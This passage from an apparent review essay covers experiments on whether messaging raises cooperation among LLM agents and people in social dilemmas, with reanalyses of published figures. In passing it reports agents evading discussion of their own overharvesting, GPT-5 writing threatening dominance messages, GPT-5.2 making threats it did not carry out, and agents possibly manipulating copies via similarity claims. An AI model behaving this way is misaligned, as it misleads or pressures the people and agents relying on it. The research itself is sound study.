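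GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose stag in the Stag Hunt. This result is more surprising, because a selfish agent in that game has a good reason to cooperate if it expects its partner to. Cheap talk can in theory help in this game, so a channel could improve on what silent agents achieve. The possible improvement depends on the payoffs and the number of players, so the right comparison for a channel is a silent group in the same study, like the one Madmoun and Lahlou ran alongside their one-word channel.

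### Past moves as signals

In the repetition condition, the same agents played each other repeatedly, saw the last three rounds, and knew that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects against a trigger strategy gains 1 point immediately but loses 1 point in each later round, and it can expect four later rounds. Cooperation is therefore well worth sustaining, and the agents got 77% of the way from universal defection to full cooperation.

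Without a channel, agents got only a third of the way to full cooperation in the public goods game. One likely reason is that an agent in a group of three cannot punish a free rider without also hurting the third player. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen also often defected in the first round of this game and of the Traveler's Dilemma, and an agent with no channel cannot explain such a move to its partners.

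Models also differ in how they respond to a partner's moves. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tended to forgive partners who defected occasionally, while GPT-4 in effect played the trigger strategy. Past moves are a poor guide to a partner that alternates between actions, as small models sometimes do when they can't send messages.

The reputation conditions gave agents a new partner each round and a record of how that partner had treated others. Reputation worked much less well than repetition in the four dilemmas. The agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Adding the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn, lowered the average score from 0.32 to 0.23. In theory that information is valuable, because agents can use it to tell a partner that defected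 to punish a cheat from one that cheated. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that in practice it may have become clutter. He adds that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting the records, which a channel could provide.

In the Stag Hunt, however, reputation brought the agents close to the maximum. This may be because a stag hunter that trusts its next partner has no reason to switch, unlike a cooperator in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

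*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2002) compared the effects of actions and words in an experiment with people. Some subjects saw what their new partner had done in the previous round, and others received a non-binding announcement of what the partner was going to do. They played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down. Both signals helped, and which helped more depended on the game. *CoopEval* doesn't make this comparison for LLM agents, because Tewolde and colleagues left out cheap talk on the grounds that it can't stop defection from being the dominant action.

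Cooperation through past moves can also harm outsiders. Firms that watch each other's prices can keep them high without talking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion.

### Mediators and contracts

The two most successful mechanisms in *CoopEval*, mediators and contracts, involve some communication. Each agent wrote a proposal for a mediator or a contract, and the agents voted. Unlike cheap talk, the winning proposal was binding.

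A contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma might require anyone who defects to give the other player 1.5 points. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, defecting yields 1.5 points instead of 3, which is less than the 2 points for cooperating. If the partner defects, cooperating yields 1.5 points instead of 0, which is more than the 1 point for also defecting.

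A mediator chooses moves for the agents that delegate to it. It could promise to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for the one that delegates if only one does. If one agent delegates, the other then gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing.

The scores of 0.70 and 0.80 therefore measure what agents achieve when they can write enforceable rules, and they shouldn't be included in the silent baseline. They do show that the models can recognize when cooperating is in their interest. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the better-scoring models became more common. The average score rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts. It fell to 0.02 with no mechanism, because GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out.

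### Strategies written in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, also studied competition between silent agents, but their LLMs wrote complete strategies before play began. For each of three prompt styles, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4o turned the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. Most of the cooperative and neutral programs started by cooperating and then roughly copied the opponent's last move.

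The researchers then simulated populations of 12 agents. After each tournament, a copy of one agent replaced another, and agents with higher scores were more likely to be copied. This continued until only one attitude remained. If an attitude had no advantage, its chance of taking over would be about equal to its initial share of the population.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the study with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, as a range across models and prompts. "Noise" means each move had a 10% chance of being flipped.

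| Starting population | Expected with no advantage | Willis and colleagues | Zúñiga Bolívar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 aggressive, no noise | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| 4 of 12 aggressive, noise | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 aggressive, no noise | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| 8 of 12 aggressive, noise | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Without noise, aggression did worse than chance in most cases, with both older and newer models. One exception was GPT-4o with the standard prompt and an aggressive majority, where aggression prevailed 66% of the time, about as often as its initial share would predict. Aggression's generally poor record is consistent with the constant defection in one-shot games, since players can retaliate only when they meet again. It is also weak evidence of how often LLMs would choose to cooperate, because the prompts assigned the attitudes.

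Noise removes much of the advantage of cooperating. Willis and colleagues suggest that it can mask aggression, because a player can't be sure that a defection was deliberate. When two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative programs played each other under the standard prompt, noise cut their average payoff from 2.99 to 2.07. A channel could plausibly help here, since an agent could say it had defected by mistake, although an aggressive agent could say the same.

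Some of the difference between the old and new results may come from which model wrote the programs. Zúñiga Bolívar had each provider's own model write them, whereas Willis and colleagues used GPT-4o for all of them. He cites later work by Willis and colleagues in which newer models made outcomes worse in populations of hundreds of agents.

### Agents that know they are alike

The standard argument for defecting in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma rests on the assumption that the partner's choice is independent of one's own. That assumption may not hold for two copies of a model. If they nearly always decide alike, an agent that cooperates can expect its partner to cooperate too. This reasoning belongs to evidential decision theory, in which an action is judged by the outcomes it would be evidence for. It is invalid under causal decision theory, because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the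 partner to do so.

Suppose that both agents plan to cooperate, and that if one switches to defecting, the other does the same with probability $b$. With the payoffs from *CoopEval*, an agent that switches expects

$$b \cdot 1 + (1-b) \cdot 3 = 3 - 2b.$$

When $b$ is above 1/2, this is less than the 2 points for cooperating, so an agent that reasons this way can cooperate purely out of self-interest.

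Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The models responded very differently:

| Model | Response to a higher similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
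| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then fell back to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions throughout, with a slow rise in cooperation |

The samples are small, with ten decisions per model at each score, but the models' written reasoning fits the results. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker even at a score of 100%, while other models used the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice.

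The source of the score had little effect on many of the models. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the researchers said that the score compared random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified such scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

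Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests. Scores based on a very hard academic exam were low, and with these the models defected almost every time. Scores based on moral choices or personality questions were high, and with these the models earned about 72% of the possible gain from cooperating. When the models rated each other's similarity themselves, they often gave high ratings even where their answers disagreed.

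This makes similarity a possible confound in experiments on free text. An agent that writes "we are the same model, so we will decide alike" may get its partner to cooperate without promising anything.

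## How much can a fixed menu or a single word achieve?

The simplest fixed menu has one message for each move, so an agent can use it only to announce a plan. In theory, that can be enough to bring about cooperation in a Stag Hunt but is useless in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Experiments with people largely match this, although the same menu can work well or badly depending on who may use it.

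### Announcing a move

In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) compared one-way and two-way announcements in two kinds of game. In a Stag Hunt, two-way announcements always led players to the better equilibrium, but one-way announcements did not. In a game with an additional cooperative strategy, one-way announcements made the better equilibrium more common than it was without communication, but two-way announcements didn't always reduce coordination failures.

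Players in the Battle of the Sexes also coordinated better when only one of them could speak. The 95% and 55% coordination rates given earlier come from *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989), in which each message named the move that the sender planned to make. A listener has a good reason to give way to a single speaker, whereas two speakers may each announce their own favourite. In a Stag Hunt, the players already agree on the best outcome, but each needs reassurance that the other will play for it, which a lone speaker doesn't get.

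Later experiments don't settle how many players should speak in a Stag Hunt. Agranov concludes that one-way announcements are highly effective, but that results with two-way announcements vary more between studies. Those studies also used different payoffs, so the number of speakers may not explain the variation.

Announcements help much less when the players' interests diverge. Agranov ran a version of the Stag Hunt in which only one player gained from reaching the better equilibrium, and messages had little effect. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment on Chicken, one-way messages raised coordination only from 48% to 53%. Agranov also describes a 2016 experiment by Feldhaus and Stauf, in which one member of a group of three had to do a costly task for the others. One member could announce whether they would volunteer. Most said they would not, and someone else then did the task. The message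 made it more likely that somebody did the task, but all of the gain went to the speaker.

In social dilemmas, announcing intended moves has had little or no effect. One-way suggestions from a group leader about how much to contribute to a public good raised contributions at first, but the increase didn't last.

### One menu in four games

*Experimental cheap talk games* (Jiménez-Jiménez and Rodero Cosano, 2021) tested one channel in four games with 400 students in Valencia, whereas most experiments on channels vary the channel and keep the game fixed. In each game, two players each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the player with the lower number won a prize. The games differed in the prize, which was either 50 points or as many points as the winning number, and in whether players who tied split the prize or each received all of it.

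The rule for ties determines whether the players can trust each other. If tied players split the prize, either can nearly double their payoff by choosing a number just below the other's, so in equilibrium both choose 0. With a variable prize, this game is a social dilemma like price competition between two firms. If tied players each receive the whole prize, neither gains by changing their number when the two match, so every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium. With a variable prize, this game is a Stag Hunt with many levels, in which the best outcome is for both to choose 100.

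Pairs stayed together for six rounds. In half of the pairs, one player could either complete the sentence "We should choose the number ..." or send nothing before each round. The blank accepted two decimal places, so this menu had 10,001 entries and could carry about 13.3 bits. The payoffs of 30 and 35 in the table were calculated from the matching rates, and the other figures come from the experiment.

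| Prize | Players who tie | Pairs that matched, silent | Pairs that matched, with messages | Average payoff, silent | Average payoff, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | Split the prize | 7% | 16% | 25 | 25 |
| The winning number | Split the prize | 3% | 14% | 14 | 18 |
| 50 points | Each get all of it | 20% | 39% | 30 | 35 |
| The winning number | Each get all of it | 9% | 45% | 22 | 44 |

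The same sentence doubled payoffs in the Stag Hunt but added only 4 points in the social dilemma, where two players who both chose 100 would have earned 50 each. The channel was identical in every game, so the difference must come from the incentives.

The gap in how often players chose the suggested number widened with experience. When ties split the prize, players chose it 48% of the time in the first round and 15% in the last. When each player received the full prize, the rate fell only from 71% to 64%. In the game with a fixed prize that players split, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so talk should have no effect. Some students still followed suggestions there, though most of them stopped within six rounds.

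How often players followed a suggestion also depended on the number suggested. In the Stag Hunt, they followed a suggestion of 100 about 82% of the time, but a suggestion of 50 only 47% of the time. Messages also helped pairs move to higher numbers. With messages, pairs that had matched on a low number and then raised their choices matched again 35% of the time, compared with 3% without messages. A player who raises their number alone loses the round, so both players have to raise theirs together, and they can use a message to settle on the new number.

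Even so, 44 points is less than half of the 100 available. Senders sent no message at 23% of their opportunities, and the listener could never reply. Both may have limited how well the pairs did.

### A learning algorithm with a list of phrases

Before LLMs, a menu was also the practical way to let software talk to people in these games. In 2018 Jacob Crandall and colleagues published a learning algorithm that chose from prewritten phrases, including proposals, threats and praise. It played repeated games with people and with copies of itself, and its levels of cooperation rivalled those between people. The algorithm chose its strategy by numerical learning and used the phrases to tell its partner about it. An agent therefore doesn't need to understand language to benefit from a menu, as long as its phrases reflect what it is doing and its partner understands them.

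### One word from each agent

Madmoun and Lahlou ran a three-round Stag Hunt with four open models from 2024: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Some groups contained one copy of each model, and others contained two pairs of agents from the same model family. In groups with a channel, each agent chose its own word, and agents read all four words before each move.

The paper's two versions give the same results for silent groups but very different results for groups that could talk. For mixed groups, the abstract published at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, reports a rise from 0% when silent to 48.3% when able to talk, while the preprint reports a rise from 0% to 96.7%.

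| Share of choices that were stag | No channel | One word, EACL version | One word, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 48.3% | 96.7% |
| Two same-family pairs | 52.2% | 50.0% | 100% |

The lower figures are each half of the higher ones, and the payoffs support the higher set. In the version with the lower rates, same-family groups with a channel earned 30.0 points per agent, with no variation between games. Three rounds pay at most 10 points each, so those agents must have hunted stag every time, a cooperation rate of 100%.

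A counting error would explain the halving. In a round with talk, each agent produced two outputs, a word and a move, and the software stored both under the label "action". If the analysis divided the number of stag choices by the total number of "actions", an agent that always hunted stag would score 50%. Silent groups produced only moves, so their rates would be correct in both versions. Madmoun and Lahlou don't give this explanation, but it fits all four pairs of figures. El Mir and colleagues measured 89% in the same game before they planted a deceptive agent, which is also much closer to the higher figures.

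The lower figures also led to a doubtful interpretation. Talk appeared to leave the rate in same-family groups unchanged at about 50% while raising payoffs from 17.9 to 30.0, so Madmoun and Lahlou argued that it mainly prevented agents from hunting stag when the hunt would fail. But failed attempts can't have been common without talk. If $s$ is the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag, and 47.8% of choices were hare, the average payoff over three rounds is

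$$3 \times (10s + 3 \times 0.478) = 17.9,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.45$. Successful stag hunting accounts for about 45 of the 52 percentage points, and only about 7% of all choices were wasted on a hunt that failed. The silent groups mostly lost points by settling for hare, and the word moved them to stag.

The agents soon settled on "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Some agents tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", which Madmoun and Lahlou found less effective, probably because those words didn't name the move. The agents used their large vocabulary much like a small menu. If those three words had shared the remaining 27% equally, each message would have carried about 1.3 bits, compared with up to 15.6 for a choice of one word from 50,000.

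The experiment didn't include a menu containing only "stag" and "hare", so it doesn't prove that such a menu would have worked equally well. The agents also chose their own words, so an agent that wrote "stag" may already have been more inclined to hunt stag than one that wrote "together".

The effect in mixed groups is also unusually large because they started at 0%. The silent prompt specified ten rounds, while the talking prompts gave no number and also hinted at coordinating. With a threshold of only 30%, four agents have no strong reason to reject stag in every round. A group that already succeeds half the time has much less to gain, as the same-family groups show, and newer models may start even higher.

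### One word with punishment

The public goods game with punishment is a harder test than the Stag Hunt. One-word messages raised contributions in this game but lowered average payoffs, and Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the lower payoffs to exploitation and punishment.

Exploitation can't lower the average payoff. When one agent contributes and another keeps its tokens, the second gains at the first one's expense, but the pot still grows by a factor of 1.6. Every contributed token therefore adds 0.6 to the group's total, whoever contributes it. Punishment does destroy tokens, because an agent pays 1 to take 3 from its target. With $\bar{c}$ for the average contribution and $\bar{s}$ for the average amount spent on punishment,

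$$\text{average payoff per round} = 20 + 0.6\,\bar{c} - 4\,\bar{s}.$$

If the games ran for the ten rounds that the rules specify, the reported payoffs imply that talking agents spent more than twice as much on punishment as silent ones, even though the talking agents contributed more. Those agents might have punished broken promises harshly. The payoffs would also fit a more ordinary explanation, that the games with talk lasted only six rounds.

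| | No channel, ten rounds | One word, if ten rounds | One word, if six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution per round | 9.6 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Total payoff before punishment | 257.6 | 285.2 | 171.1 |
| Reported payoff | 184.4 | 127.5 | 127.5 |
| Total lost to punishment | 73.2 | 157.7 | 43.6 |
| Spent on punishment per agent per round | 1.8 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

With six rounds, talking agents would have punished the same amount per round as silent ones. Their average payoff would have risen from 18.4 to 21.3 tokens per round, which would have reversed the result.

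A second experiment suggests the same thing. Madmoun and Lahlou raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 4.0, and the preprint reports that a one-word channel brought contributions to 100% while payoffs rose from 457.9 to 480.0. When all agents contribute everything at this multiplier, each earns 80 tokens per round, so ten rounds should have paid 800, but the reported 480.0 is the payoff for exactly six rounds.

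The EACL version reports this test with three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview. It also reports earnings of 480.0 with talk, but without a channel the agents contributed nothing and earned 192.1. An agent that keeps all its tokens gets 20 per round, or 120 in six rounds, so the silent games must have lasted longer than six rounds. An agent would earn 200 in ten rounds, and a little punishment would explain the difference from 192.1. Neither version mentions different lengths for silent and talking games, so this is an inference from the payoffs, but it is reason enough to distrust the claim that one word reduced the agents' earnings.

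The success at a multiplier of 4.0 has a separate weakness. Four players share the pot, so each contributed token returns 4.0/4 = 1 token to its owner and gives every other player a token too. Even an agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to hold back, so the game is no longer a social dilemma. The result therefore doesn't show whether one word would persuade agents to cooperate when doing so would lower their own scores.

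Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation without a channel. Agents first played simpler games, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote lessons from those games for their later prompts. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, agents trained on the full sequence averaged 153.6 tokens, while untrained agents averaged 211.7. The trained agents had learned from several of the simple games that defection wins, and some then defected from the first round of a longer game. The untrained average is well above the 184.4 for silent groups in the comparison with talk, so payoffs without a channel seem to vary considerably between sets of runs.

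### Signals that start without a meaning

LLM agents know what "stag" means before they play. Researchers use evolutionary models to study whether a signal that starts with no meaning can support cooperation. In these models, agents follow fixed strategies, and strategies that earn more become more common.

Suppose that everyone hunts hare and nobody sends signals. A few new agents then start sending an arbitrary signal. They hunt stag with anyone who also sends it and hare with everyone else. Theorists call this a secret handshake. The newcomers earn as much as the original agents when the two groups meet, and more when they meet each other, so they spread. The signal now predicts stag hunting, although nobody assigned it that meaning.

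Imitators can send such a signal and then hunt hare or defect. Whether they succeed depends on the game. The table uses the two-player Stag Hunt of Buscemi and colleagues and the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier.

| Your payoff | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| You are a silent hare hunter or defector | 2 | 1 |
| You use the handshake and meet another who does | 4 | 3 |
| You imitate the signal and meet someone who uses the handshake | 3 | 5 |
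| You use the handshake and meet an imitator | 0 | 0 |

In the Stag Hunt, a rare imitator earns 3 where honest signallers earn 4, so the handshake can last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the imitator earns 5 instead of 3, so imitators multiply until the signal is worthless. Cooperators can then start again with a signal nobody else is using. A larger message space gives them more signals to switch to, and this advantage doesn't depend on what the messages say.

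*Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case. Its agents can send one signal or stay silent, then choose whether to give up some payoff so that a partner gains a larger benefit, which is a simple form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A strategy specifies whether to signal, what to do if the partner signals and what to do if the partner is silent. This gives $2^3 = 8$ strategies, including the handshake and its imitator. In four of the eight, the agent defects against a partner who signals, so the signal has no guaranteed meaning.

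The strategies also differ in how much reasoning they require. An agent needs no extra reasoning to always signal and cooperate, or to always stay silent and defect. Every other strategy requires reasoning that lowers the agent's payoff. When handshake users are rare, each one takes this loss in every encounter but gains only when it meets another cooperator who signals, so it needs to meet such partners often.

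Song and colleagues placed 2,500 agents on networks where each had about four neighbours. Agents usually copied a neighbour who was earning more, but they had a small probability of switching to a random strategy, called the exploration rate. Without exploration, most populations ended up near full cooperation or full defection and stayed there. Adding exploration made complete defection much less common.

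Cooperation peaked when about one update in a thousand was random. According to Song and colleagues, occasional random updates break up settled groups of defectors and let cooperators form clusters, which grow and shrink in cycles. More frequent random updates disrupted the cooperators as well. When random updates were very frequent, the cooperation rate approached 50%, but only because agents choosing among the eight strategies at random cooperate half the time.

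This result required the network. When any agent could meet any other, cooperation disappeared without exploration and barely recovered with it, even though the agents had the same signal.

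## How much does free text raise cooperation?

Agents with a free-text channel can announce a move, as they can with a menu, but they can also argue, bargain, explain and apologize. Most experiments measure the effect of free text by comparing it with no channel. Cooperation usually rises, often by 30 percentage points or more, but a few experiments found no gain or even a loss.

### Experiments with people

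Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have studied how talking affects cooperation between people. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effect sizes from this work, expressed as $d$, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The last column of the table converts $d$ into a more familiar quantity, assuming that cooperation follows a bell curve in both groups.

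| Communication | Effect ($d$) | Silent participants who cooperate less than the average talker |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.01 | 84% |
| Face-to-face | 1.21 | 89% |
| Written | 0.46 | 68% |

Written messages are the closest comparison for LLM agents, and their effect on people's cooperation is less than half that of face-to-face talk. Balliet also found that communication raised cooperation more in larger groups than in smaller ones, and that whether people talked before or during a repeated game made no significant difference.

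Part of the advantage of meeting in person may come from judging the other player. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) found in an experiment that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. It attributed about 74% of this increase to "type recognition", in which players worked out how cooperative their partner was and acted accordingly. Agents can't see each other's faces, but they might still learn something about a partner from how it writes.

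*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2025) compares cooperation rates across many Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games. Its main regression covers 2,340 records. The coefficient for communication is 0.866 on a log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of cooperating by about 2.4 and would raise a cooperation rate of 50% to 70%. In games where partners change, the coefficient for rewards and punishments would raise the same rate to 58%.

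Studies with and without communication may differ in other ways, but Jin and colleagues largely confirmed their results with meta-analyses of changes made within single studies. Communication raised cooperation more in games with a sharper conflict of interests. The regression doesn't separate written from spoken communication.

### Agents that share a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of shared resources that was an early test with LLM agents. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk freely. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to pasture and clean river water.

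The group can take 50 tons every month, or 10 tons per agent, without depleting a full lake. If every agent takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty the lake in the third.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 or earlier, with five runs per version. They counted a run as a survival if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o did best, with a survival rate of 53%. Several models, including Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, caught an average of exactly 20 tons per agent over the whole run. Across five agents, that equals the 100 tons in the lake at the start, so they must have emptied it in the first harvest, before they could talk.

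The comparison with silence therefore covers only the four models that survived more than 10% of the time:

| Model | Runs that survived, with talk | Over-usage, with talk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 21% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 47% |

Over-usage is the share of harvests that exceed the sustainable limit. Piatti and colleagues report that agents without communication overused the resource by 22% more, but don't specify whether they mean percentage points. The four models average about 24% over-usage with communication. Without it, the average would be about 46% if the 22% means percentage points, but only 29% if it means a relative increase. The runs varied so much that a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. Since the reported difference is highly significant, percentage points are the more plausible reading.

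Over-usage is also a poor predictor of whether the resource lasts. Llama-3-8B destroyed its resource immediately with over-usage of 20%, while Claude 3 Opus had over-usage of 21% and its resource lasted an average of seven months. The effect of silence on survival would be more informative than its effect on over-usage.

To find out what the agents talked about, Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort every utterance into one of eight types, which they combined into three groups:

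| Group | What it includes | Share of utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Persuading, seeking consensus, disagreeing | 54% |
| Information | Sharing facts, pointing out problems, proposing solutions | 45% |
| Relational | Excusing one's own behaviour, punishing others | 1% |

One of the researchers labelled 100 random utterances by type and agreed with GPT-4-turbo's label 72% of the time, so the gap between the negotiation and information types may not be real. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a catch limit at or below the sustainable level. An agent that had taken too much usually avoided the subject.

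Talking only partly protected groups against a greedy agent. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximize its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the newcomer started with a large catch but reduced it after talking with the others.

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared people and LLM agents with and without a communication channel. Both groups did better when they could talk. People gained less because they already coordinated well without talking, but the LLM agents still did not reach the human level. Neither group used many messages to make joint commitments or check that others were keeping them.

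### Public and private messages

GovSim's agents always talked in front of the whole group. Seyedin and colleagues varied who could read the messages in a public goods game. Each group had five copies of the same model and no manager, and they ran each condition five times for 20 rounds. Each cell below gives the cooperation rate, which counts any contribution above zero as cooperation, followed by the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

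| Model | No channel | Private | Public | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100%, 10.0 | 100%, 16.6 | 100%, 20.0 | 100%, 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5%, 10.0 | 100%, 10.0 | 100%, 12.4 | 100%, 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97%, 9.7 | 98%, 13.5 | 100%, 15.1 | 100%, 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5%, 5.6 | 31.5%, 3.3 | 99.5%, 15.0 | 93%, 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 4.5%, 0.4 | 77.5%, 12.2 | 95%, 19.0 | 95%, 19.0 |
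| Qwen Plus | 0%, 0.0 | 15.5%, 1.2 | 55.5%, 5.3 | 62%, 5.7 |
| Average | 59%, 5.9 | 70%, 9.5 | 92%, 14.5 | 92%, 14.7 |

Public messages raised the average cooperation rate from 59% to 92%, and adding private messages made no difference. Grok and Qwen account for three-quarters of the rise, because three of the other models were already contributing something almost every time. Messages had a wider effect on the size of contributions. For example, Claude's cooperation rate was already 100%, but its contributions doubled. The larger contributions raised the average payoff from 23.6 to 28.7 tokens per round, out of a possible 32.

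Private messages were also free text, but they raised the cooperation rate only to 70%, and Gemini contributed less than it had with no channel. Seyedin and colleagues argue that private messages lead to side deals that nobody can enforce, while public messages create norms that the group then follows. Private messages also have a more basic problem in a group of five, because an agent that writes to one other agent leaves three without any reassurance, although everyone's contribution affects everyone's payoff.

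The differences between models are less reliable than the average. Seyedin and colleagues also ran silent groups in a separate baseline experiment under the same conditions. Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in the baseline, compared with 55.5% in the silent groups of the messaging experiment, and DeepSeek cooperated 64% of the time, compared with 97%. Using the baseline figures makes the average for silent groups 63%, which hardly changes the overall effect. However, it reduces Gemini's gain from public messages from 44 percentage points to 3.5 and raises DeepSeek's from 3 to 36. Seyedin and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs.

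It is also unclear how the messages worked. The paper's shortened prompt requires each agent to give its message and its contribution in a single reply. If the experiment ran that way, agents contributed before they could read that round's messages, so a message could influence other agents only in later rounds. Writing a public promise might also have changed what the sender did next.

Models can use the same public channel very differently. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents chose between restraint and war, and public messages reduced war overall. Yet 48.6% of GPT-5's messages contained language about dominance or striking first, compared with 0.2% of Claude Sonnet's. Claude Sonnet appealed to trust in 37% of its messages. A channel can apparently reduce conflict on average even when one of the models using it often writes threatening messages.

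### People who talk to GPT-5.2

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) paired people with an LLM agent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The 234 participants played for money at two British universities. Most were in three groups that knowingly played GPT-5.2, while people in a fourth group played each other. The payoffs were 37 for defecting against a cooperator, 30 each if both cooperated, 17 each if both defected and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Everyone played seven games, and after each round there was an 80% chance that the game would continue.

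| Partner and channel | Participants | How often participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, three-minute chat before the first round | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, two-minute chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person, 40-second chat before every round | 54 | 76% |

One chat at the start raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and more chats added less than one point. The first chat's effect on mutual cooperation was a $d$ of about 1.2, calculated from the averages and standard deviations. This is as large as Balliet's effect for face-to-face talk in human studies, although $d$ tends to be larger here because each participant's average covers 30 rounds, which varies less by chance than a single choice.

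The improvement came from the human participants. GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in about 90% of games or more, with or without a chat, whereas participants did so 58% of the time without a chat and 92% after the initial chat. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of participants who could not chat played a strategy of always defecting, compared with 2% to 6% of those who could. When cooperation broke down in a game without a chat, the human had defected first 99.6% of the time.

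With these payoffs, a player choosing between the trigger strategy and constant defection should pick trigger if the partner is at least 27% likely to play it too. Many participants who couldn't chat may have thought the chance was lower than that, or may have felt free to exploit a machine. Anwar and Georgalos ran the games without chat at a different laboratory from the games where participants chatted with GPT-5.2. They don't expect this to have mattered, and a difference between two student populations is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points.

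Anwar and Georgalos reanalysed data from an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) to see whether people also need only one chat with each other. In that experiment, people played other people with the same payoffs and the same chance of another round.

| Channel | Cooperation with GPT-5.2 | Cooperation between people, Dvorak and Fehrler |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 49% | 26% |
| Chat before the first round | 84% | 79% |
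| Chat before every round | 85% | 90% |

In Dvorak and Fehrler's game, players saw their partner's move through a signal that was wrong 10% of the time, and the payoffs followed the signal. This noise makes cooperating riskier, because the belief that the partner will cooperate must be at least 40%, rather than 27%, to justify the trigger strategy. It therefore makes more sense to compare the differences between channels than the levels of cooperation. Between people, chatting before every round raised cooperation by 11 percentage points more than the first chat alone.

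Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further chats add nothing with GPT-5.2 because it cooperates so reliably that the players have little to repair. The noise is another possible explanation. When one move in ten appears as its opposite, even two committed cooperators will regularly seem to betray each other, and they need to talk to clear this up. The new experiment can't separate these explanations because it has no group of people who chatted with each other only at the start. Balliet found no clear benefit from talking during a game instead of before it, so the noisy experiment may be the exception.

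Anwar and Georgalos also checked whether players did what they had written. Players who promised to cooperate as long as their partner did kept this promise 94% to 98% of the time. They carried out threats to punish in only half of the 108 cases where the partner then defected. These figures combine messages from people and GPT-5.2, although the paper presents them as a finding about the human participants. By the paper's counts, when players could chat before every round, people made only about 14 threats and GPT-5.2 made about 545. People made about 33 of some 960 conditional promises. The results therefore mostly describe GPT-5.2, which kept its promises but often did not punish a partner it had threatened.

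### Where free text failed to help

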